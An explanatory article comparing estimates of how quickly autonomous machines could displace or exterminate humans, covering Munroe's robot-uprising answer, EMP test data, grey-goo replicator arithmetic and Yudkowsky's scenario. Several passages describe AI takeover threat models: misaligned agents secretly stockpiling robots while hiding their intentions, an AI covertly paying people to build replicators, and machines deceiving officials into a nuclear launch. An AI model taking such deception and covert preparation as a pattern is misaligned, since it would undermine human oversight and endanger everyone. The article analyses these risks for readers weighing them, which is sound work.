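# How quickly humans could be displaced by autonomous machines: estimates and their assumptions

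## What the estimates measure

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with or without robot bodies, take control of the world from people. Researchers, novelists and others have estimated how long it would take, and their answers differ by a factor of hundreds of millions. The cartoonist Randall Munroe, in *Robot Apocalypse*, expected a revolt of existing robots to end quickly, with most laboratory robots stuck in nearby rooms within hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, compared losing to a very capable system with everyone on Earth dying "within the same second", a line that AI Impacts, a research group, has quoted and disputed. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that gives dates for its events, ends in mid-2030. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, is at the long end of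 the range.

These writers disagree about what machines could do, but they also timed different things. Munroe timed a revolt that fails, Yudkowsky timed the extinction of humanity, and Yampolskiy timed the wait before anything hostile happens. Much of the spread in their estimates comes from this difference, and that part disappears once each estimate has a stated start and end.

### Where the clock stops

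*Displacement* means humans lose control of the world's territory, resources and institutions to machines, whether or not they die. *Collapse* means the systems that feed, power and govern large populations stop working, though many people may survive. *Extinction* means no human remains alive.

None of these implies another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) bases its whole analysis on that point: worldwide disruption need not lead to collapse, nor collapse to extinction, and evidence for one does not establish the next. The order isn't fixed either. People could remain numerous and prosperous after losing all control over civilisation's direction, and extinction could happen without a separate collapse first.

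Their own definitions are stricter than the ones above, because they count collapse or loss of control only when it is permanent. That suits a study of humanity's whole future but works poorly for timing an event. They note that a society that has failed to recover by some date may still recover later. Timing an event requires the looser definitions, under which it occurs when people lose control or when the food and power stop coming.

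Extinction is the most clearly defined of the three and the hardest to reach. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a catastrophe could kill billions and still leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has died out. If an attack left only survivors who could not have children, and no technology could help them, extinction would be inevitable, but the last person might not die until eighty years later.

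### Where the clock starts

An estimate depends as much on its starting point as on its end point. *Preparation time* is the time machines need to gather the means of displacing humans before they act openly. *Execution time* runs from the first open hostile act to the chosen end point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made nearly the same distinction in his takeover scenario, which a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* divides into four phases. The AI first depends on its programmers, then improves itself, then prepares in secret while hiding its intentions, and finally acts openly, which is when execution time begins.

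A hypothetical example shows how much the figures can differ. Suppose AI agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps, through software or a robot, to reach a goal) someday run most of the world's ports, power grids and factories. They are misaligned, meaning their goals differ from the ones their makers intended. For ten years they do their jobs well while secretly stockpiling robots, spare parts and generating capacity. One Monday they lock people out of every control system, and by Tuesday no government can move a train or pay a soldier. Food and clean water run short. Three months later the cities are empty, but scattered farming villages carry on and the machines ignore them.

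The takeover could accurately be reported as taking ten years, one day or three months, depending on what is measured. The preparation time was ten years. The execution time was one day to displacement and three months to collapse. There is no execution time to extinction, because the villagers are still alive.

The two durations also depend on each other. Ten years of stockpiling made the one-day lockout possible, and agents that moved in the second year would have faced a longer fight. Yampolskiy's argument for a long wait depends on this link. He reasons that an advanced AI might be functionally immortal and so lose little by delaying, while people come to rely on its systems for infrastructure, security and even essential decisions, until they could hardly resist. The argument is weak where it assumes that waiting is safe. An AI system whose makers plan to replace it next year, or one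 that expects a rival system to move first, has a reason to act within the time it has instead of waiting decades.

Some routes to displacement involve no open hostile act. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer reclaim any of them. Execution time then has no starting point, so an estimate can only measure how long the whole handover takes.

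### Dates and odds

How long displacement would take is a separate question from when it will happen and how likely it is. Two statements from September 2026 address the timing and the likelihood. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems in line with their makers' intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* printed both statements at length. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* put the date and the odds within a few lines of each other, so a hasty reader could mistake them for two versions of one forecast.

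Coxon gave a date and Hubinger gave a probability, but neither said how long displacement would take. Coxon's sentence would fit a war that began in 2027 and killed the last person just before the decade ended, or an attack that lasted one second in the decade's final week. The probability and the date are also hard to combine, because Hubinger's ten-year period runs to 2036 and extends past Coxon's deadline.

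Both statements are weak evidence, because Coxon was reporting what colleagues believe, partly from private conversations, and Hubinger was giving a personal judgement. Hubinger added that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about *superintelligence*, an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, which he thinks could arise once AI systems improve themselves.

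The same person can also forecast different end points at different times. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon later told the *Wall Street Journal* that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". This date is several years earlier than Coxon's previous one, but it is probably for a different event, because things getting out of control is displacement at most, and perhaps only the start of it. The same article reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could come in the next few years. His phrase covers extinction and anything he considers about as bad, which may be a sensible way to express alarm but doesn't give an estimate a definite end point.

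### The robot war, and Kevin Warwick

Most people first met the idea of machines displacing humans in fiction. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". In it, artificial servants rise up in anger and slaughter most of humanity, and the secret of making more robots is lost as a result. Later films, especially *The Terminator*, popularised the idea of a long war against malicious machines. Such a war makes a better story than a sudden extinction, which is an example of what Bostrom calls "good story bias". Some stories have no such war. In the novel *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer takes command of the world and rules over living people. Scholars who take the possibility seriously tend to expect neither a long war nor malice. Several of them expect a takeover attempt to succeed or fail fast, and expect the harm to be a by-product of goals unrelated to hatred of people.

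Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) at Reading University, brought the idea to a wide British public in the 1990s. *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995) reported his forecast that an intelligent machine "life form" could begin to take over by the end of the 21st century. His book *March of the Machines* appeared in March 1997. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), published the next day, he argued that humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster, and that machines will become more intelligent than humans. He wrote that an intelligent network with no means of acting on the physical world could only run banks, trade and the stock exchange, but one with a military presence could decide to fire first. By his account, switching off one's own machines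 during a war would then be deadly, and nobody could switch off the Internet because it is too big and people depend on it too much.

Warwick ended with humans displaced but not extinct, living in slavery, on farms and perhaps as pets. A revised 1998 edition, *In the Mind of the Machine*, has a chapter set in 2050. Fehlinger (1999) copied long passages from it to a mailing list in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*. In those passages, machines keep many people as labourers, partly because people cope well with rough ground, and a few wild humans survive by living underground much of the time. Warwick added two things to the film version: people survive their defeat, and it happens through dependence, which requires no army of robot soldiers. He gave dates, the end of the twenty-first century and 2050, but did not add an estimate of how long displacement would take. The 2050 date belongs to a worst-case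 picture rather than a forecast.

Andrew (1999), in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of that edition, took the warning seriously but found two faults in its reasoning. Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it nearly a tautology that the more intelligent party will win. He also compared machines with the unaided human brain, whereas the real contest would be between a breakaway group of machines and people working with machines that had stayed loyal. Andrew thought a takeover rather less likely on that comparison. The second objection is the better one, but it assumes that loyal machines would exist. If one AI system ran everywhere and every copy had the same fault, people might have none on their side.

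### Four assumptions behind every figure

Warwick and Andrew disagree partly about what infrastructure the machines control at the outset, what they need, and what people cannot live without. In the invented story, the lockout takes a day only because people had already connected the ports and grids to the agents. Without those connections, the agents would have to seize each port by force. If people still staff the power stations, chip factories and repair shops, the machines also depend on them and would lose their own supplies by killing them.

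Energy and materials are a second limit on how quickly machines could displace humans. Warwick's 1997 article does not cover where the machines would get their electricity, metal and spare parts. An estimate that leaves out these supplies can give any number of robots for any date.

The machines' motives matter mainly because they determine what the machines need by the end. A system whose goal is to take the world's resources has to outlast the people who now hold them, so it must be able to run without people. A system that places no value on its own survival could strike much earlier and with far less preparation. Neither case requires hatred, and Sienicki and Sienicki list several other sources of catastrophic behaviour, including badly specified objectives and harmful use by people.

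The remaining assumption is the *speed of action*. Software can copy itself to another continent in minutes, but a cargo ship takes weeks to get there, and a power station takes years to build. Whether an estimate is in seconds or decades depends heavily on which of these processes its author treats as the slowest necessary step.

Where that step is the making of more machines, simple arithmetic links speed to preparation time. The *doubling time*, T, is the time in which a growing quantity doubles. If there are N0 robots at the start, the number after a time t is

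N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

If 1,000 robots double in number every year, there will be about a million after ten years (1,000 × 2^10). If they double every six months, they will go through twenty doublings in that time and reach about a billion. The time needed to reach a given number is t = T × log2(N/N0), where T is the doubling time, N0 is the starting number and N is the target. Growing from a thousand robots to a billion takes about twenty doublings, which is twenty years if T is one year and twenty months if T is one month. Starting with ten times as many robots saves only about 3.3 doublings.

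An estimate of this kind therefore depends above all on T, which the formula holds constant. Real factories run short of copper, electricity or people who can fix the machines, and then T grows. T could also shrink if the robots became better at building robots.

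## Today's machines reprogrammed to attack: Randall Munroe's answer of 2012

Munroe worked on robots at NASA before he became known for the webcomic *xkcd*. In 2012 he began *What If?*, a column of serious answers to absurd questions, and the fifth question was how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. Boing Boing shared his answer with its readers on 1 August 2012 in *howto survive a robot uprising*.

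Munroe assumed that nobody invents anything new and that every machine starts to "blindly attack us using existing technology". This settles most of what an estimate has to assume. Preparation time is zero because the machines all turn hostile at once. Doubling times don't matter because the machines build no copies of themselves, and their only motive is to do harm. The remaining question is how many people the machines of 2012 could reach with the limbs, sensors and fuel they had.

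### The inventory

Munroe began with laboratory robots, most of which would run into the door and fall over. A few would be able to turn a doorknob, or would find the door open, but would then have to get over the rubber threshold. Most of these would end up in nearby bathrooms, attacking a paper towel dispenser they had mistaken for a person.

A 2015 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave Munroe's answer some support. Scientific American's essay on the contest, *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*, described two-legged robots trying everyday tasks such as climbing stairs and turning valves. The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, completed eight of the nine tasks, and only three teams got their robot out of a stationary car. The teams had entered to do these tasks, so a laboratory robot suddenly reprogrammed to attack would probably have done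 worse.

Munroe next considered phones. They could run up credit card bills and make piercing noises, but they could touch people only by vibrating off a table onto their toes. Parked cars are heavier and faster, and most cars are parked at any moment. But few cars in 2012 could detect where they were going without a driver. They would have to accelerate blindly, and there are far more trees and telephone poles to hit than people.

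Cars already on the road would be more dangerous, mainly to the people inside them, and here he did a sum. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and a moving car averages about 30 miles per hour. A year has 8,766 hours, so:

3,000,000,000,000 miles ÷ 8,766 hours ≈ 342 million miles driven in each hour

342 million ÷ 30 miles per hour ≈ 11.4 million cars

American cars cover 342 million miles every hour. If each moving car travels at 30 miles per hour, about 11 million must be moving at any moment, which Munroe rounded to ten million. This is an average over day and night, so the rush-hour figure would be higher. If the assumed speed is 40 miles per hour instead, the estimate drops to 8.6 million.

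Munroe thought those ten million drivers and a few million passengers would be in real danger. The cars could control the throttle, cut the power steering and fire the air bags. Drivers would still have a steering wheel mechanically linked to the wheels and a parking brake, although he had found that a car drives easily with the brake on. He expected "a heavy toll, but not a decisive one". Even if all those drivers and passengers died, perhaps 15 million people, that would be about one American in twenty, and nearly 300 million would still be alive.

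Factory robots are the biggest robots, but they are fixed to the floor, so people could leave. Fighting robots from television contests can't climb onto a kitchen counter. Bomb-disposal and riot-control machines are few and mostly in storage, and Munroe thought a couple of firefighters could subdue any armed prototype that got loose. Military drones worried him more, but they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many would be shut in a hangar when the attack began.

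Munroe wrote that the revolution "would end quickly", but he didn't give a number of days. The longest time he gave for any part of it is the few hours after which most of the laboratory robots are stuck in bathrooms. He based his conclusion on a list of obstacles: doors, poor sensors, small numbers and empty tanks. The list covers only machines that attack people directly. It leaves out the computers in power stations and waterworks, which could do great harm just by stopping, and mentions the financial system only in passing. A complete version of his scenario would have to include these systems, which would make a quick end much harder to defend.

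Appel (2012), in *Bugs In The Robot Revolution*, relayed a different objection from a commenter on another site, who agreed that robots could do only limited damage to people but thought that other people could do far more. Munroe's own exception to his answer works the same way.

### Computers that lie to people

The exception is the nuclear arsenal. Munroe wrote that launching a nuclear weapon takes a human decision in theory, but computers carry the messages and display the information at every level of that decision. In his scenario the machines control all of those computers, so they could show an attack that isn't happening or send an order that nobody gave. Some people would ignore the order, but he was sure others would obey it.

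Shlomo Zilberstein, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, told Live Science's *Science Fiction or Fact* that the technology to build a system that destroys the world already exists, but that nuclear-armed states would never let a computer make launch decisions, because it might have a bug. This is a good answer to the film version, in which a computer fires the missiles itself, but it doesn't address Munroe's scenario, in which computers have no authority to launch anything and only misinform the people who do.

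Whether the deception would work depends on how many independent sources those people can check. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed nothing. In Munroe's scenario the radar would have shown missiles too. People would also have to work out that machines, not a foreign government, were responsible for what they saw. Attribution was a central problem in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

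If the deception worked, the slow machines in the inventory would hardly matter. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so an attack could destroy many cities in under a day. A nuclear war would not necessarily kill everyone, and Munroe did not claim that it would.

### The electromagnetic pulse

Munroe ended with an argument for hope, in which he changed the machines' goal from only destroying people to taking over. This would require the machines to survive, and he reasoned that nuclear weapons might be worse for them than for us. Radiation from a nuclear explosion knocks electrons loose in the air, producing a burst of radio-like waves called an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), which induces high voltages in wires and circuits. People and computers tend to be in the same places, so the machines couldn't hit people without also hitting computers. He added that a few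 explosions in the upper atmosphere, where the effect is much stronger, might wipe the machines out "almost completely".

The argument has to be tested separately for low and high explosions. The *Attack Environment Manual* (1987) from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, explains that an explosion near the ground produces an intense but largely local pulse. According to FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*, damage to the power grid's large transformers generally stops within a few miles, while surges through the wiring can damage unprotected equipment plugged into wall sockets up to 9 miles away. Power cuts may extend tens of miles beyond the blast damage, but they last hours to days. An attack on cities would therefore destroy the machines in those cities, as Munroe expected, and leave most machines elsewhere working. An attacker that chose the targets could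 spare the places it needed.

A high-altitude explosion reaches much further. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, seriously considered Munroe's idea as a last resort against an AI system that had spread around the world. Engineers assume a peak field on the ground of about 50 kilovolts per metre (kV/m). One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field is less than half the peak over most of that area and exceeds three quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland.

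Tests have partly shown what such fields do to machines. The US EMP Commission, an official advisory body, tested 37 cars and 18 trucks in a simulator and reported the results in *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008). It also used tests of similar equipment to estimate when ordinary office and server equipment would fail.

| Field at the machine | Effect |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 kV/m | Ordinary computers begin to malfunction |
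| 8 to 16 kV/m | Ordinary computers begin to suffer damage |
| Below 25 kV/m | Few effects on cars |
| About 30 kV/m and above | Three of 37 running cars stopped |
| About 50 kV/m | Peak field under a high explosion, and the limit of the simulator |

The cars and trucks that were switched off during the pulse showed no effect. Of the running cars, three stopped but would have needed only a restart, one needed its dashboard repaired, 25 had nuisances such as blinking lights, and eight showed no effect. Three running trucks stopped, and one had to go to a garage.

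These results probably understate the danger. The Commission stopped testing a car as soon as it showed any fault, so a car whose dashboard blinked at a low field strength was never tested at a higher one. Futurescience's *EMP Effects on Vehicles* also says that very few vehicles were tested at the simulator's full strength, and that some of the Commission's own staff thought its wording misleading. The newest car in the sample dated from 2002. Even so, the finding about parked cars weakens Munroe's argument, because most of the cars in his inventory are parked and the pulse might leave them ready to drive.

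Computers indoors would also be better protected than Munroe supposed. Vermeer notes that a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth. A peak field of 50 kV/m outside would then be 5 kV/m inside, enough to make servers malfunction but below the level at which the Commission expected damage to begin. Some data centres would be much less protected, because concrete and masonry block less of the field and long cables can carry the surge into a building.

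The power grid is more exposed, because its lines are long and stand in the open. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* lists power plants among the things such a pulse could shut down. Experts disagree about how badly the grid would suffer. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, tested the relays that protect the grid, and its results differed from the Commission's. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) argues that EPRI may have greatly underestimated how many relays would fail. If the pessimists are right, a machine that came through the pulse undamaged would soon have nowhere to recharge. That is a better reason than Munroe's for machines to avoid nuclear weapons if they are to survive. Losing the grid would hurt people at least as much, since they need it too.

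Munroe's "few lucky strikes" would also not be enough. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at more than three quarters of the peak field would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They would have to be set off at intervals, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that the next depends on. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look like a first strike, and they might retaliate. Shielded robots might survive while people lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight them. In Munroe's scenario, people would also have to launch the weapons through the same computers that the machines control.

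The argument that the pulse would deter the machines fails if they aren't trying to survive, and Munroe's original rule has them attack blindly, with no plans for afterwards. At most, the pulse would leave fewer machines to hunt survivors after the war had already done its damage. Munroe closed by asking whether the computers had ever played tic-tac-toe. The question alludes to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer learns from that game that a nuclear war has no winner, and the joke likewise assumes a machine that is trying to win.

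### The inventory in 2026

Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* (2012) presented Munroe's column as a reason for calm, which was fair for the machines of the time. But Munroe ruled out new technology only for the sake of the question, and he noted that technology was constantly improving, so the obstacles he described need to be checked again.

Munroe's first obstacle was that most robots could not leave the room. Some now can, so a closed door is no longer a dependable defence. explain xkcd's *1955*, from a fan site that annotates Munroe's comics, describes a 2018 video in which a four-legged robot with an arm opens a door by its handle and holds it for a second robot. One demonstration doesn't show that a robot could get through any door, or what it could do with its hands on the other side.

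Cars have changed more. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis, and *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that they had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Munroe's parked cars were harmless mainly because they could not find anyone. Waymo's cars have to detect pedestrians to avoid them, and under Munroe's rule the cars would use the same ability to hit people.

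There are few such cars, however. Waymo has about 4,000 and hopes to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. About half the fleet is concentrated around two cities. Bloomberg counted more than 1,200 of the cars around San Francisco and more than 900 around Los Angeles, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*.

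Munroe's calculation can also be applied to Waymo's fleet. Its cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter without a driver, or some 23,000 miles an hour. At the 30 miles per hour he assumed, about 760 of them are moving at any moment. At 20 miles per hour, which allows for slower city traffic, about 1,100 are. Either figure is at most about 0.01 per cent of the 11 million cars moving on American roads, and a fleet five times as large would be at most about 0.05 per cent.

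Robotaxis also depend on people. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026) notes that the company needs depot staff to charge and maintain the cars, and remote operators to help them in difficult situations. If 4,000 cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, each averages about 140 miles a day. An electric car can go a few hundred miles on a charge, so if the depot staff fled, most of the fleet would probably stop within two or three days, or sooner if the cars were chasing people at top speed.

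Ordinary cars lie somewhere between these taxis and the blind cars of 2012. Many new ones have cameras or radar that let them brake for a pedestrian, and software that can steer to keep them in lane, although a driver can usually overpower it. A smaller number lack the defence that Munroe relied on. Tesla's Cybertruck has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so if it were reprogrammed to attack, the driver could turn the steering wheel without any effect. Many models also have an electric parking brake instead of a hand lever, so the driver depends on electronics to apply it. Munroe's ten million drivers would therefore have fewer ways to fight back today, especially in the newest cars.

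Drones have changed the most since 2012. Munroe was considering large aircraft that fire missiles and are kept in hangars, which only a few armed forces owned in any number. In the war in Ukraine, both sides now use small, cheap explosive drones, which factories make by the million. A shortage of drones therefore no longer protects people there, but limits on fuel and ammunition still do, because a small drone typically flies for well under an hour on its battery and can explode only once. A soldier must also attach the battery and the explosive charge before use, so most of the stock would be unable to take off if a revolt began without warning.

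This protection holds only as long as the soldiers refuse to help. In a 2018 comic (reproduced in explain xkcd's *1968*), Munroe drew a timeline on which AI becomes able to control swarms of killer robots before it rebels, and he marked the period between the two as the part that worried him. During that period people would be giving the orders, so the drones would have people to charge and arm them.

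## Microscopic machines that copy themselves

Munroe's robots fail partly because they can't copy themselves. The shortest estimates of how long humanity would last are based on microscopic machines with that ability.

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the public to *replicators*, machines that build copies of themselves, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book was about nanotechnology, by which he meant molecule-sized machinery that builds things atom by atom. Drexler warned that tough replicators resembling bacteria could outcompete real bacteria, spread like blowing pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The biosphere includes all life on Earth, so his estimate covers the time from the first replicator's escape to human extinction. He thought a simple laboratory accident could set this off. Other nanotechnologists came to call the danger "grey goo".

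Figures from Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, show how doubling leads to the estimate of "a matter of days." *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examined how fast replicators could eat the living world, which he called ecophagy. He estimated the mass of the smallest plausible replicator at about 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms. Living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of such machines. By the doubling formula, a single machine would reach that total in about 109 doublings.

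Drexler had calculated that a molecular factory could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, 109 doublings take some 30 hours. Freitas thought a very simple replicator might need only 100 seconds, which would reduce the total to three hours. He calculated a little over two hours because his formula assumes that each finished part starts work at once instead of waiting for the rest of the machine. At one second per copy, the formula gives 76 seconds for the whole biosphere, but he considered that speed probably unachievable. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, which is close to Drexler's rate, but they can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity.

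Doubling also makes the process hard to notice until very late. Ten doublings before the end, the machines have consumed only about a thousandth of what they will eventually consume. If they copy themselves every 100 seconds, this is about 17 minutes before the end.

Calculations like these assume that no machine wears out, as Freitas and Merkle pointed out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). If every machine broke down after making two copies, one per cycle, the population would still grow by about 62 per cent each cycle and would need about 157 cycles instead of 109 to reach the same size. It would not grow at all if every machine broke down after a single copy.

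### Spread, materials and energy

The calculation so far assumes that every replicator has food within reach, but replicators would have to travel to find it. Freitas assumed that machines this small would move at about the speed of the wind, 10 metres per second. From a single starting point, they would need about a month to reach the far side of the Earth. More starting points shorten this time, but only by the square root of their number. A hundred sites would reduce it to about three days, and a million sites to about 40 minutes. However, someone would first have to carry replicators to all of those sites, so preparation would take longer.

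The need to collect materials also slows the machines down. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of the human body by weight but only 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust, so replicators built mainly of carbon would consume living things rather than rocks. Sulphur is the scarcest ingredient relative to need. The designs Freitas examined contain 19 to 41 times as much of it, by weight, as living tissue, so a machine might have to process up to 41 times its own weight in living tissue to collect enough. A copying time of 100 seconds could then become more than an hour, and 109 doublings would take about five days. Freitas presented this as a limit on early designs, and a replicator that needed less sulphur would not face it.

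Living matter would supply the replicators with energy as well as carbon. A square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of it, which holds roughly ten times the energy that a full day of bright sunshine delivers to the same area, so eating it would be much faster than living on sunlight. But building a kilogram of machinery would take about 100 megajoules (MJ), according to an estimate that Freitas took from Drexler, and a kilogram of wood contains only about 19 MJ. Freitas conceded that food alone might not supply enough energy to convert everything. The living things that were eaten would still die, and their leftover carbon could end up in the air as carbon dioxide.

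### Waste heat and the twenty months

Nearly all the energy the replicators use ends up as heat, and Freitas considered this the tightest limit on their speed. If they worked too fast, they would overheat the material they feed on. His best-known figure, about 20 months, is the time they would need if they warmed the Earth by only 4°C.

The calculation starts with what there is to convert. Freitas put the biosphere at 5 × 10^15 kilograms. At 100 MJ for each kilogram, the total heat is

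5 × 10^15 kg × 10^8 joules per kg = 5 × 10^23 joules

The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. In Freitas's simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the planet radiates 2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 watts, where T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). At 281 K, about 8°C, this equals the 1.75 × 10^17 watts that arrive as sunlight. At 285 K the planet radiates about 1.85 × 10^17 watts. A rise of 4°C therefore leaves room for about 10^16 watts of extra heat, and

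5 × 10^23 joules ÷ 10^16 watts = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months

which Freitas rounded to 20. He labelled the result as the time for the final doubling alone, and he estimated that the whole heat-limited period lasts twice as long. But 5 × 10^23 joules is the heat from converting the entire biosphere, and only half of it falls in the final doubling, so 20 months fits the complete process better.

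Replicators that double every 100 seconds would reach the limit of 10^16 watts of heat once they weighed about 10 million tonnes in total. Starting from one machine, this would take under three hours. They would spend the remaining 20 months converting the rest of the biosphere slowly enough to stay within the limit.

To finish sooner, the machines have to release the same heat in less time, which makes the surface hotter. Freitas thought a rise of 4°C was close to the smallest that climate measurements of the time would detect immediately. The table gives his minimum times for several temperatures and levels of efficiency.

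| Rise in surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 39°C | 6 to 7 weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Replicators that consumed the biosphere in 12 days instead of 20 months would raise the Earth's average surface temperature to the boiling point of water, and satellites would detect the heat long before then. Freitas wanted satellites to monitor the whole surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots. Taking longer than 20 months would hide the heat, but living things would start to grow back. He estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the biosphere each year to outpace regrowth.

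Some of Freitas's simplifications make the replicators look faster than they would be. Greenhouse gases would add to the warming, and a surface less perfectly black than he assumed would lengthen the times by about 40 per cent. Other simplifications make the replicators look slower, since the oceans could absorb all the heat from burning the biosphere and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. Freitas replied that the heat would appear on leaves and soil, under a thin layer of still air that conducts heat poorly, but he left the mixing effect of wind for others to study.

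Freitas's figure for the total heat is more doubtful. He estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10^23 joules, a fifth of the heat he attributed to the replicators. The rest would have to come from sunlight, which adds no heat because it warms the ground whether or not a machine uses it first. If only the burned matter counts, the replicators could finish in about four months without exceeding the 4°C limit. Collecting the sunlight would then be the slower step, taking about nine months for machines that covered the whole planet and captured a tenth of the light. The 20 months is therefore a rough guide to how long machines of this efficiency might take.

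### Whether a warning would be enough

Freitas concluded that defenders would have plenty of time. Within weeks, the software developer Hal Finney disputed this in a mailing list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He thought the 20-month case made no sense, because it supposes replicators that stay cool to avoid notice while they eat the entire living world. People would notice the destruction itself, such as the loss of New York, without checking the global temperature, so an attacker could not stay hidden and would have no reason to go so slowly.

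Finney also questioned the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Drexler's estimate describes machinery whose designers are not trying to save energy, but designers of a stealthy replicator would try hard to save it. Plants use only 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Freitas had worked out a case with a 19°C rise that would take about seven months, and Finney noted that at 10 MJ per kilogram it would take about three weeks. Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory, and Finney wrote that everything could then be over in minutes. He cited the 76-second figure, which ignores waste heat, but the table shows 17 minutes even with waste heat included.

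Freitas expected the machines to be wasteful because they would have to digest an enormous variety of living material, and because early nanotechnology was unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes, which have had billions of years to improve. These are good reasons to doubt the 17-minute figure, but weaker reasons to doubt the figure of 10 MJ per kilogram, which is only about four times better than a plant's.

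Finney's strongest point was that detecting replicators doesn't stop them. Freitas expected defensive machines to win because their makers could stockpile them, they would not have to copy themselves while fighting, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one. He gave the example of a fleet of about 10^21 microscopic inspectors that would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney replied that such a fleet would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, while the replicators it was meant to fight were less efficient than grass. A world able to build the inspectors would probably have faced much better replicators first. Four years later, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* still called effective countermeasures feasible, but said they would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

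Replicators might also do most of their growing outside living things. Freitas calculated that machines living on rock and sunlight would need at least 2.6 years to match the weight of the biosphere. He also considered machines that multiply on the seabed, using carbon stored there, before moving onto land. He thought these could be detected from a slight warming of the deep water once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total, which would require monitoring sea floor temperatures worldwide.

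### Everyone in the same second

Yudkowsky's claim that everyone could die "within the same second" comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everybody. The claim also depends on replicators, but in his example they don't eat the biosphere. A very capable AI system pays or persuades people to do the first laboratory work, and they don't know they are dealing with an AI. Their work leads to machines that multiply using sunlight and elements from the air. The machines travel around the world on high-altitude winds, get into people's bodies and hide there until a timer goes off.

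The second is an execution time. It excludes the time spent designing the machines, making the first ones, growing the stock, spreading it and waiting. The attack is so short because a timer makes every machine strike at a set moment, whether the last one reached its position a week or ten years earlier.

One case in Freitas's paper gives an idea of how long some of the preparation might take. In this case, which he called "gray dust", airborne replicators live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, much like Yudkowsky's. Their growth depends on how fast they can collect carbon and light. Starting from a single machine, they would block 1 per cent of the world's sunlight in about 1.85 days and nearly all of it three and a half hours later. After that they would shade one another and stop growing exponentially. These times exclude spreading, which would take about a month at ordinary wind speeds.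 The jet streams, at 30 to 75 metres per second, could carry machines halfway around the world in three to eight days, but the smallest would take years to sink to the ground through still air, so they would need another way down. Even with a working replicator on the first day, preparation would probably take weeks.

Freitas also calculated how much machinery would kill a person through mechanical damage alone. About 42 grams of microscopic machines in the body would kill in one second, while one milligram would take about 60 years. At 42 grams each, killing eight billion people would require roughly 340,000 tonnes of machines, and it is hard to believe that nobody would notice them. Yudkowsky doesn't say how his machines kill, and a method that needed much less material would avoid this problem. But a smaller quantity might not kill instantly, and he gives no figure for the amount of material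 or the time it would take to kill.

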